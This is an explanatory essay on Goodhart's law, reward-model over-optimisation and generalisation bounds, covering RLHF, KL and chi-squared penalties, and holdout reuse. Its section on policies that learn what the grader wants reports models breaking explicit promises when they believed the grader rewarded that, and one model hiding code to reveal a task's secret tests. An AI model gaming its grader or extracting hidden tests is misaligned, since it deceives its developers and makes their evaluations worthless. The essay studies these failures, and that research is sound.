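
Majka and El-Mhamdi work out two cases of dependence. In one, target and error are jointly normal with variances a and b and covariance c, and the target's share of a high score is (a + c)/(a + b + 2c). If a = 1 and b = 0.25, the share is 80% under independence, 71% when c is 0.25, and 100% when c is −0.25. The target keeps improving under selection as long as a + c is positive, which is guaranteed if the target varies more than the error. They call this outcome benign. When a + c is negative, higher scores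 go with a worse target from the start, so an ordinary correlation check would reveal the problem.

In the other case, low values of the target come with a wider spread of errors. The target has an exponential distribution with mean 1, and the error follows a power law overall. Selecting for high scores then selects for candidates with the widest spread of errors, and the average target tends to zero, its minimum. If the smallest possible error is 1 and the chance of an error above x is 1/x², the average target among scores above 100 is about 0.0001. If the chance is 1/x³, so that huge errors are rarer, the average is even lower, at about 0.000001. Majka and El-Mhamdi use "strong" only for this fall to the minimum. By their definition, the power-law column in the table is only weak, because its average returns to 100 bits rather than zero.

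El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an even worse example, in which the target has a maximum but no minimum, like the shortness of a description. The proxy's error averages zero and has the same variance at every value of the target, but its tail is slightly heavier where the target is worse. As selection on the proxy gets stronger, the average target value falls without limit. Testing the proxy for bias and typical error would not reveal this problem.

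Light-tailed error doesn't guarantee that stronger selection will keep raising the average target without limit either. Kwa and colleagues take a standard normal target and add a standard normal error to the score only when the target is between −1 and 1, so the score is exact outside that range. Very high scores then come almost entirely from candidates inside the range with large errors. They state that the average target tends to zero, but it actually tends to 1, because candidates with targets near 1 need smaller errors to reach a high score. Their conclusion still holds. If the error had the same distribution at every target value, the average would rise without limit, so making the score exact for the best candidates makes the result of selection worse.

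Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, because developers can't write down what they want from a general-purpose AI system and so can't measure the tail of the error. They acknowledge that the theorems cover only particular families of distributions but consider the strong form a plausible default. Their argument is weaker for step 1, because the description length of a predictor under a stated prior has an exact definition, and in the case of coherence, anyone with the model can compute it.

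### Four ways for a complexity score to fail

The additive model describes only part of the problem. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, which often occur together.

In regressional failure, selection favours lucky scores, as in the best-of-1,000 example. Suppose someone estimates how many bits each of many policies needs for 1,000 answers by sampling 50 of those answers at random, then picks the policy with the lowest estimate. The winner will tend to be a policy whose 50 sampled answers happened to be easier to predict than the rest. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as the easiest kind of failure to correct, since Bayes' rule gives the right discount. In the example with 300-bit predictors, this discount halves the apparent saving.

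In extremal failure, the search reaches predictors unlike those for which the relationship between proxy and target held. Low curvature often accompanies good generalisation in ordinary training, but in networks with biases, some of the flattest solutions only memorise the examples. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish this change of regime from cases where the proxy is a simplified formula and the terms it omits grow under selection. Mutual predictability is such a formula, because it omits most of the description length when each answer follows from the others.

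Causal failure occurs when someone changes the score without changing the target. Rebalancing the two layers of a small ReLU network cut its curvature by 98% while leaving every output unchanged. Any complexity measure that depends only on the outputs therefore stays the same, even if it correlated strongly with curvature across trained networks.

Adversarial failure requires another agent with its own goals. If a competition rewards the smallest compressed model, a team can move most of its model into the program that unpacks the file, because the organisers don't count that program's size. Better statistics on honest entries would not predict this.

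### Why an exact complexity term is immune

If the score is the exact description length under a prior fixed in advance, the error is zero for every predictor, so Step 1 can't fail even under an exhaustive search.

The bound still contains a noisy quantity, the training error, and choosing the lowest of many training errors produces a winner's curse of its own. The complexity term is an allowance for it. With N labels, the standard error of a training error is at most 1/(2√N), and the best of K such errors is too optimistic by at most √(2 ln K) standard errors on average. The product is

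√(2 ln K) · 1/(2√N) = √( ln K / 2N )

This is the complexity term for K predictors of equal weight. For the 1,000 coin-toss rules and 500 students, the lowest training error underestimates the true error by about 7.2 points on average. The formula gives an allowance of 8.3 points, or 10.3 for a bound that holds with 95% confidence. The union bound applies this allowance to every predictor before the search begins, so it covers whichever one the search returns.

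The generalisation bound does not account for mistakes in an estimated complexity term, so the search can exploit them to lower the apparent bound. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) shows the same optimism when a decision is chosen to minimise a sample average and then evaluated using that same average.

More data of the same kind may not help. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a model that is accurate on average, learned from randomised data and checked on a separate sample. The model predicts a large benefit from the decision that looks best, but the real benefit is zero. The optimiser has chosen a decision from a region with little data, where the model is much less accurate. A complexity estimate checked on ordinary predictors can likewise be inaccurate for the predictors an optimiser selects.

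Using the most extreme of several estimates can add to the problem. *Decision System Engineering* considers ten bidders for the same item, one of whom knows its exact value. That bidder wins only if the other nine all underestimate it, which happens about once in 500 auctions. Likewise, someone who collects ten estimates of one predictor's description length and uses the shortest will almost never use an exact one.

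The guarantee can still hold when the estimate is bad if one computes the exact description length of the final predictor, as with coherence. In the best-of-1,000 example, this replaces the false limit of 0.29 with a valid limit of 0.38.

### Capable optimisers and proxies specified in few bits

Nobody has an exact formula for what people want. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* how much information about such a target a proxy must contain before a highly capable agent can safely maximise the proxy. In their model, a designer gives every outcome a true reward between −1 and 1, and an agent that knows its environment perfectly maximises a proxy reward.

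They compare the result with two baselines. The first is the average reward from the best policy chosen with no knowledge of the environment or the true reward. Such a policy is useless but harmless. The second, V̄, is the average reward from maximising the best proxy that contains no information about what the designer wants. They expect V̄ to be much lower, because the agent would rearrange the world for an arbitrary purpose. An outcome counts as catastrophic if its reward falls below a threshold V† between the two baselines.

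To reach the threshold on average, the proxy must contain at least

(1/p) · KL( V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2 )

bits of information about the true reward. Here σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward when the agent maximises the uninformed proxy, and the divergence is between two coin tosses with the given probabilities of heads. The number p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome, averaged over environments, for the most attainable outcome. The factor 1/p appears because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be possible. Identifying one good outcome isn't enough, so the proxy must in effect contain a list of about 1/p alternatives.

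How much information the proxy needs depends on the values assumed. With V† = 0.5 and V̄ + σ̄/2 = 0.01, the divergence is 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits, or about 0.3 megabytes, which is not much. But Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes, and that a contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. Their conclusion that a safe proxy needs a prohibitive amount of information depends on those estimates as well as on the theorem.

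The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning one outcome's reward gives no information about any other's. A second theorem relaxes this by grouping outcomes into known cells, with the same reward for every outcome in a cell. The factor 1/p then depends on how easily the agent can reach a cell. Marklund and colleagues argue that this factor can still be enormous, but they assume that the outcomes in a cell are either all attainable or all unattainable. If a broad cell, such as "nothing important changes", is attainable half the time, the requirement in the example drops to about five bits.

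One fixed rule determines all description lengths under a known prior, so they are not independent in this way. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out specifying low complexity exactly. It is more relevant to specifying the goal that low complexity is meant to serve.

Marklund and colleagues also have a positive result for weaker optimisers. However few bits the designer can supply, some proxy within that limit and some strength of optimisation give a better average result than the harmless baseline. The only condition is that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in true reward. In the model, the agent starts from an even mixture of those policies and multiplies the weight of each by e^(λ × proxy reward), where λ is the strength of optimisation. For small λ, the gain is about λ times the average covariance between proxy and true reward over the starting policies. A weakly informative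 proxy can therefore help as long as the agent stays close to policies for which the correlation holds. They call this result "Goldilocks' Law". It shows that a suitable strength exists, but not how to find it.

### Must maximising a proxy do harm?

Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argued in 2020 that proxies fail under very general conditions. In their model, the state of the world has several valuable features, the proxy omits some of them, and limited resources force trade-offs. Maximising the proxy then drives every omitted feature to its lowest possible value. If one of them were higher, the optimiser could lower it and use the freed resources to increase something the proxy measures.

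In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth accepts this result but objects to the condition under which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell conclude that the proxy does harm. In one of his examples, the features are happiness x and beauty y, their sum is the true value, and resources limit them to 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. Maximising x alone leads to x = 4.25 and y = 0, for a total value of 4.25. This is a loss for a world that starts at (3, 3), with a value of 6, but a gain for one that starts at (2, 2), with a value of 4. The condition holds in both cases, so it doesn't imply that maximising the proxy leaves the world worse off. It also excludes any measure of value with a lower limit, although proxies can fail for such measures too.

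Neth proposes a replacement condition called Actual Balance, which holds when some feature omitted from the proxy is now above its minimum and every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. Under this condition, maximising the proxy must eventually do harm. The argument is valid, but Actual Balance assumes most of the conclusion, so one has to check whether it holds in each case. Neth also notes that the result concerns only the long run, so maximising the proxy may bring gains first.

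We can test this with a proxy that measures only simplicity and omits training accuracy, judging the result by the guarantee with 500 labels. If half of the true answers are "yes", the simplest predictor answers "yes" everywhere, takes zero bits and has a guarantee of 44%. Maximising simplicity therefore lowers the guarantee from 49% to 44% if we start with the earlier 300-bit predictor, but raises it from 43% to 44% if we start with the 100-bit one.

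In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, omitted features fall to their minimum only if sacrificing them always frees something that the proxy rewards. The test does not meet this condition. Training accuracy falls to 50% rather than zero because making a constant answer less accurate would not make it any simpler.

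## What happens to the guarantee when the proxy is a learned reward?

Developers commonly train chat models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of outputs, and a reward model learns to give higher scores to the ones they prefer. The developers then optimise a policy, the language model that produces the outputs, for high scores. The reward model may have a tight generalisation bound on outputs like those in its training data, but optimisation changes which outputs the policy produces. The bound on its error for the new outputs grows with the size of that change, and can become vacuous after modest optimisation.

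Optimising a learned reward breaks one of the six conditions for a valid guarantee, which is that labelled and target cases come from the same distribution. But the optimiser causes the shift in distribution, so we can often measure it and work out how much of the bound still holds.

### Carrying the bound over to a new policy

Let e(y) be the size of the reward model's error on output y, and suppose that a generalisation bound limits its average under the reference policy, the model before optimisation. The density ratio w(y) is how many times more likely y is under the optimised policy. Summing over all outputs,

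average error under the new policy = Σ π_ref(y) · w(y) · e(y) ≤ (largest w) × (average error under the reference policy)

If the new policy produces an output that the reference policy never does, the ratio is infinite and nothing survives.

The largest ratio may belong to a handful of outputs that hardly affect the average. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a limit that takes all the ratios into account:

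average error under the new policy ≤ √( (1 + χ²) × (mean squared error under the reference policy) )

Here χ², the chi-squared divergence, is the average of (w(y) − 1)² under the reference policy. It is zero when the two policies are the same. Because this limit uses squared errors, it suits many small errors better than a few large ones.

### Best-of-n sampling

The simplest way to optimise against a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which draws n outputs from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest score. An output can be returned only if it is drawn, and by the union bound the chance of drawing it at least once is at most n times its probability under the reference policy. The density ratio is therefore at most n.

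With an average error of 0.02 under the reference policy, the limit is 0.32 at n = 16. At n = 64 it is 1.28, which is vacuous for rewards between 0 and 1. To bring the limit at n = 16 down to 0.02, the average error would have to be at most 0.00125. Since the bound on the generalisation gap shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, that would take about 256 times as many labels.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) derive the exact probability that best-of-n returns a given output y in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. If F is the chance that a random output from the base model scores no higher than y, and F⁻ is the chance that it scores strictly lower, this probability is Fⁿ − (F⁻)ⁿ. So 1 + χ², where χ² is the divergence of best-of-n from the base model, is at most n²/(2n − 1), which is roughly n/2 for large n.

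Both limits are close to the actual values in the following example. Suppose that 98% of outputs have true rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the reward model scores them exactly. The other 2% have a true reward of 0, but the reward model scores them 1. The average error and the mean squared error are then both 0.02.

| n | Average proxy reward | Average true reward | Error limit from the largest ratio | Error limit from Cauchy–Schwarz |
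|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| 16 | 0.96 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 0.27 | vacuous | 0.80 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 0.01 | vacuous | vacuous |

The true reward peaks at 0.76 when n is 7, and from n = 34 it is lower than with no optimisation. The proxy reward rises throughout, so it can't be used to tell when the true reward starts to fall. The error limit guarantees that the average true reward is at least the proxy reward minus 0.02n, and this lower bound peaks at 0.75 when n is 6. Someone with a trustworthy bound on the average error could therefore stop close to the best n without measuring the true reward.

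### Low error does not ensure low regret

Regret is the shortfall in true reward compared with the best policy available. In the example, regret approaches its maximum of 1 even though the reward model's average error is only 0.02. Lukas Fluri and colleagues proved general results of this kind in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024). For a given data distribution that covers every possibility, a sufficiently low average error guarantees low regret. But for any fixed error threshold above zero, there are data distributions under which a reward model within that threshold can still lead to high regret. They found that similar problems persist when a penalty keeps the policy close to the reference.

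The order of these two statements matters because of the density ratio. If the reference policy produces an output with probability q, an average error of ε allows an error as large as ε/q on that output. Ruling out a serious error there requires ε to be well below q. A language model gives most long answers such a small probability that no realistic amount of labelled data could make ε low enough without further assumptions about how the reward model generalises.

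Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) show in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that the regret of best-of-n can be at least about √n · ε, up to logarithmic factors, where ε is now the root-mean-square error under the reference policy. The Cauchy–Schwarz upper bound also grows with √n, so it can't be improved much for best-of-n without assuming more about the errors.

### Measuring over-optimisation

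The standard experiment is in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Measuring the true reward at every stage of optimisation would have required an enormous number of human judgements, so Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters in place of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels, then optimised GPT-3 models against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

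They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy to the optimised one. With the gold score set to zero at the start, two formulas fitted the results:

- best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β ln d)

Here α sets the early gains and β the later losses. Under the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. Under the reinforcement learning formula, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and loses all its gains at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

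Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation. More data helped too, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, and its gold score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence as a smaller policy's. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same score, so KL divergence can't be used to compare the two methods.

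Gao and colleagues computed the KL divergence for best-of-n as ln n − (n − 1)/n. Beirami and colleagues later proved that this is only an upper bound. If a model has two equally likely outputs, the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is close for long texts, because the same text rarely appears twice among n samples, so the correction matters little for these experiments.

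The same pattern appears in direct alignment methods, which train the policy on the comparisons themselves, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods when GPT-4's judgements replace the gold score. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline.

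How the peak depends on the amount of preference data remained unclear until Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived a limit. If the true rewards of different outputs are independent normal variables with standard deviation σ, then after M comparisons and with a KL divergence of at most K,

gain in true reward ≤ σ · √( 2 · min( K, ln(1 + 2pM) ) )

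where p is the share of all possible outputs that are relevant to a given prompt. The KL divergence worth spending therefore grows only with the logarithm of the data, and doubling the number of comparisons justifies at most another 0.69 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of KL divergence). With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit from 3.8σ to 5.2σ.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, over that same range of comparisons. They recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with n up to 8,192. A straight line in √(ln M) explained 97–99% of the variation in these peaks with noiseless labels and about 95–96% with noisy ones. For the smallest proxy, a line in ln M fitted equally well, so the evidence is stronger for the logarithm than for the square root.

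The theorem describes a ceiling on true reward, but not a decline under further optimisation. Its ideal proxy is the average true reward given all the comparisons. A policy's average score under that proxy equals its average true reward, so optimising the proxy can't lower true reward on average. Trained reward models fall short of this ideal. They also generalise to new outputs, whereas in the theorem's model a comparison between two outputs carries no information about a third. Finding the peak in the experiments required the gold scores, which a developer with only a proxy doesn't have.

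### Can a KL penalty prevent it?

RLHF usually maximises the proxy reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference policy, where β sets the strength of the penalty and is unrelated to the β in Gao and colleagues' formulas. The optimal policy is the reference policy with each output's probability multiplied by e^(proxy reward/β), then rescaled so the probabilities sum to 1.

If errors lie between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality limits the rise in average error to √(KL/2), which is 0.07 at a divergence of 0.01 nats. At 2 nats the limit reaches 1 and is vacuous, and useful optimisation often goes further. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. The gold score depended on how far the policy had moved, with or without a penalty, though they warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

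Without a limit on the size of the errors, the penalty may achieve nothing. A reward is heavy-tailed if very high values become rare more slowly than under any exponential distribution. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policies have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

The proof takes all outputs whose proxy reward exceeds a very high threshold t and raises their total probability to c/t. These outputs then add at least c to the average, however high t is, while the KL divergence from the reference policy tends to zero as t grows. Suppose the reference policy's proxy reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³, so that it exceeds a million with probability 10⁻¹⁸. A policy that exceeds a million once in 100,000 outputs, and otherwise behaves like the reference policy, raises the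 average proxy reward by at least 10 with a KL divergence of about 0.0003 nats. If the high scores are errors, the true reward hardly changes.

The chi-squared divergence of this policy is about 100 million, so a penalty on that would have caught it. The two divergences differ because KL averages the logarithm of the density ratio, while chi-squared averages the ratio itself. Even the chi-squared limit requires a finite mean squared error, which some heavy-tailed errors don't have.

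Kwa and colleagues also show that relaxing the KL penalty raises the average true reward without limit if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit. This result depends mainly on independence, which lets the factor e^(proxy reward/β) split into one factor for the true reward and another for the error. The true reward therefore ends up distributed exactly as if the policy had been optimised for it directly with the same β.

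Some of the KL divergence still goes into raising the error instead of the true reward. If the true reward and the error are normal with variances a and b, optimising the proxy to a divergence of K raises the true reward by an average of a · √(2K/(a + b)). When the variances are equal, this gain is about 71% of what an exact reward would give. The gain grows with the square root of K, as the gold score roughly does early in the experiments, but unlike the gold score it never peaks.

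Kwa and colleagues looked at the scores that Starling 7B, an open reward model, gave to 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model, and found them roughly normal. They also searched for inputs with extreme scores. The best one they found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence, while raising the average score by only 0.03. This is evidence of light tails, though they could search only a tiny part of the space. But light-tailed errors that are independent of the true reward would not make the gold score fall, and it did fall in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on the true reward, a case their guarantee doesn't cover.

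### Where the true reward turns down

A fall can also come from limits on what a policy can do, even when the errors have no randomness. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes each policy by its occupancy measure, which is how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps weighted less. The expected reward is a linear function of these frequencies, and the possible frequencies form a convex shape with flat sides.

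As a simplified example, suppose a policy has two adjustable qualities, accuracy x and flattery y, each between −1 and 1. The true reward is 2x − y and the proxy is 2x + y. Starting from (0, 0), the proxy rises fastest in the direction (2, 1). Moving in this direction also raises the true reward, because the angle between the gradients of the two rewards is 53°, less than a right angle. At (1, 0.5) the true reward is 1.5 and accuracy has reached its maximum. Only more flattery can now raise the proxy, so optimisation follows the boundary to (1, 1), where the proxy has risen from 2.5 to 3 and the true reward has fallen to 1.

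Karwowski and colleagues turn this into a stopping rule. If the angle between proxy and true reward is at most θ, optimisation should stop when the gain in proxy reward per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy's reward vector. In the example, this threshold is 0.8 × 2.24 = 1.79. The gain per unit is 2.24 up to the boundary and 1 along it, so the rule stops optimisation at the boundary, where the true reward peaks.

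They tested the idea in small simulated environments, such as grids and random networks of up to 512 states. Across 30,400 combinations of environment, reward and settings, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3%. The stopping rule prevented all of these falls, but it also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops as soon as any true reward within the angle θ could start to fall. In the example, if people had slightly valued flattery, so that the true reward was 2x + y/2, stopping at the boundary would have missed a rise in true reward from 2.25 to 2.5.

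The rule also needs a correct upper limit on the angle. If the true angle is larger than that limit, the policy may do as badly as one optimised without the rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from the reward model's training data or from expensive expert judgements. The occupancy measure also takes a lot of computation for large systems.

### Penalties that come with a guarantee

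A correlation between proxy and true reward is easier to estimate than the angle, and Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, derive a guarantee from it. Suppose that the correlation is r under the reference policy, and measure both rewards in standard deviations under that policy. Then

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) · ( gain in proxy reward − √( (1 − r²) · χ² ) )

The proof starts by writing the standardised proxy as r times the standardised true reward plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder with mean zero and variance one under the reference policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the new policy can raise the average remainder by at most √χ². Multiplying this bound by √(1 − r²), subtracting it from the gain in the standardised proxy, and dividing by r gives the result.

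With normally distributed proxy scores and a correlation of 0.9, the guaranteed gain from best-of-n peaks at 0.71 standard deviations when n is 9, and is negative by n = 64. With a correlation of 0.5, it never exceeds 0.14 and is negative from n = 6. These are worst cases, and if the two rewards were jointly normal, the gain at a correlation of 0.9 and n = 9 would be 1.34.

The theorem assumes that the new policy does only what the reference policy sometimes does, and that r is known. It also requires the chi-squared divergence between occupancy measures. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, this equals the divergence between the distributions of answers, but for an agent that acts over many steps the two can differ greatly. Laidlaw and colleagues compared several penalties in five environments. The table gives the true reward in three of them, in thousands for traffic and glucose. For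 each type of penalty, it shows the strength that worked best.

| Training | Traffic control | Insulin dosing | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared penalty on actions | −1.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| Chi-squared penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −47.6 | same as on actions |
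| True reward | −0.93 | −43.4 | – |

In the insulin task, the proxy puts weight on saving money. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step takes almost the same actions as the reference policy, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. Penalising the change in states prevents this. In RLHF, the chi-squared penalty outperforms the KL penalty by only about half the standard deviation between KL runs. Choosing the best strength for each penalty required the true reward, so these figures show what is possible with good tuning. The theorem's lower bound on the gain may not be positive for any policy, but if it is positive for the trained policy, that policy has improved.

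Huang and colleagues use the chi-squared divergence when choosing among sampled answers. Best-of-n's only setting is n. A larger n makes good answers more likely to appear but also raises the risk of picking an overrated one. If the learned reward has root-mean-square error ε, then in the worst case no choice of n gets the regret below about ε^(2/3), even when the reference policy often produces good answers. The best possible methods reach a regret of about ε. For ε = 0.02, leaving out constants and logarithms, the two regrets are 0.07 and 0.02.

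Their alternative, inference-time pessimism, has a separate setting for caution. It aims for the policy that maximises the proxy reward minus β times half of χ², which has the density ratio

w(y) = max( 0, (proxy reward of y − λ) / β )

The algorithm draws N answers, finds the λ that makes the average of w equal to 1, and accepts answers at random with probability proportional to w. For rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, no density ratio can exceed 11. Under a KL penalty with the same β, ratios can approach e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The KL-penalised policy can also fail to achieve the best possible regret, whatever the value of β.

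With the right β, the regret of inference-time pessimism is at most a constant times √(C · ε²), where C is 1 + χ² for the policy it is compared with. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor. Once N is large enough, drawing more answers can't lower performance below the guaranteed level. But the right β depends on C and ε, which a user may not know, and the guarantee is weak if good answers are very rare under the reference policy.

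In their experiments, the benefit of pessimism depended on the quality of the reward model. One experiment tested Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, on school mathematics. With the weakest of four reward models, best-of-8,192 lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the reference policy, while pessimism left it about the same. With the strongest, best-of-8,192 raised accuracy by 13.1% and pessimism raised it by 12.4%. Many of the differences were within the margin of error, and the comparison favours pessimism because they reported results for its best β but did not tune n for best-of-n.

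### Policies that learn what the grader wants

In all these results, the reward model's error on a given output is fixed. Gao and colleagues expected that their formulas might break down once policies could actively manipulate the proxy, which their GPT-3 models were not capable enough to do. Later models reason about how they will be scored. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reinforcement learning makes a model act on its beliefs about the grader, the automated process that scores its outputs.

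The researchers took successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each version on invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty. The other copy's documents described a grader that rewards honesty and a leadership that prefers finishing the task at any cost. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

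| Version of o3 | Broke the promise: grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended mostly on what it believed the grader wanted. A broader test used harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, in 14 sets of tasks. On average, the models increasingly sided with the grader over users and developers as training went on. Their choices changed comparatively little when neither party was the grader, which counts against the explanation that later versions simply learn the documents better. However, the trend varied between tasks and comes from a single training run.

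Training gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to exploit flawed tests had a similar effect, raising its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points. Højmark and colleagues also cite an evaluation by the research organisation METR in which GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model, hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests.

A bound on the reward model's error can't reveal this change in the policy. When the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that follows the grader and a model that follows the developers produce the same outputs, with the same density ratios and the same errors. Their outputs differ only where the grader is wrong or absent, and the labelled sample provides no information about either model in those cases.

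## How can a guarantee be kept valid after heavy optimisation?

The most reliable way to get a guarantee for a heavily optimised predictor is to test it on labels that the optimisation didn't use. Other remedies change the search by adding labels to the objective, stopping early, or choosing at random among good options instead of taking the best. Almost all of these methods need labels or some other measure of the target, so they are weakest on tasks that people can't label.

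### Testing on fresh labels

The procedure is to optimise the proxy for as long as one likes, freeze the resulting predictor, and count its mistakes on N labelled questions drawn at random from the questions that matter. Because the predictor existed before the draw, Hoeffding's inequality for a single predictor applies, with no complexity term. Solving it for the sample size gives

N = ln(2/δ) / 2ε²

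Estimating the accuracy to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence requires an N of 3.69/0.005, or 738. This doesn't depend on how many candidates the search tried.

Testing K predictors at once requires a failure probability of δ/K for each, so 2/δ becomes 2K/δ. N is about 1,476 for 40 checkpoints, one for each round of the Gibbs sampling experiments, and only 3,501 for a million predictors. With 95% confidence, the checkpoint with the best test result has a true accuracy within 10 points of the highest true accuracy among the 40.

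Fresh labels make steps 1 and 2 unnecessary, because a test on them measures accuracy directly instead of inferring it from complexity. The test can reveal over-optimisation but can't undo it. After a poor result, it's natural to change something and test again, often on the same labels.

### Reusing the same labels

The figure of 1,476 assumes that the 40 checkpoints do not depend on the test results. If the result for one checkpoint influences the next, the later checkpoints depend on the labelled sample and the calculation no longer applies.

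In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) generated a training set and a holdout set of 10,000 examples each, with 10,000 random attributes and a random label per example, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. They picked 500 attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was not too small. A classifier that let these attributes vote was over 63% accurate on the holdout set. Each attribute's correlation with the holdout labels was only about 0.015, but the vote combined 500 of these chance correlations. If 10,001 predictors had been fixed in advance, a holdout set of this size would have kept each one's measured accuracy within 2.5 points of its true accuracy.

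Their remedy is an algorithm called Thresholdout, which stands between the developer and the holdout set.

1. The developer submits a predictor, and the algorithm computes its accuracy on the training set and on the holdout set.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 points plus some random noise, the algorithm returns the training accuracy.
3. Otherwise it returns the holdout accuracy with noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget of corrections.
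4. Once the budget is spent, it stops answering.

The developer therefore learns almost nothing about the holdout set except when a predictor overfits. In the random-label experiment, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting. The number of labels it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of queries, but the constants in the proof are huge. For 40 queries, a margin of 5 points and a budget of one correction, the proven bound requires about five million labels. Testing each of 40 successive predictors on its own fresh sample would take 59,040 labels. With these constants, Thresholdout saves labels only above about 3,000 queries per correction. Dwork and colleagues don't intend the constants for direct use, and their experiment used much looser settings.

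Restricting the feedback to one bit per submission gives a more practical guarantee. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had Claude agents search for good models while learning only whether each submission beat the best so far. After 50 submissions and seven improvements, there are about 14 million possible histories, because the first submission always counts as an improvement and the other six can fall anywhere among the remaining 49. Each history leads to one predictor, so the choice of predictor depends on at most about 24 bits of information from the labels. The weighted union bound then applies, with the histories serving as the code for predictors.

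| What the test must cover | Labels for ±5 points at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| One predictor | 738 |
| 40 predictors fixed before the test | 1,476 |
| The seventh improvement in 50 adaptive submissions, with one-bit feedback | 4,418 |
| 40 adaptive submissions, each with fresh labels | 59,040 |
| 40 adaptive queries through Thresholdout, by its proof | about 5 million |

On all eight tasks, the agents did at least as well on held-out data when restricted to one-bit feedback as they did with full scores.

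Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, apply the same counting argument to systems that repeatedly modify themselves. Their method, REUSE, tells the system only which change, if any, was accepted, and divides the permitted failure probability among all possible histories of these decisions. With probability at least 1 − α, every accepted change is a real improvement. They tested REUSE on a program that classifies types of woodland, with a language model proposing up to eight changes in each of 200 rounds. With 2,000 evaluation examples, 20.7% of the changes accepted by the least careful rule were not improvements, compared with none for REUSE. But accepting the best-scoring change each round raised true accuracy by 7.04 points, against 7.02 for REUSE, despite producing 75 false improvements over 30 runs. REUSE did not produce a better final program,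 so its main benefit here was a trustworthy record of progress.

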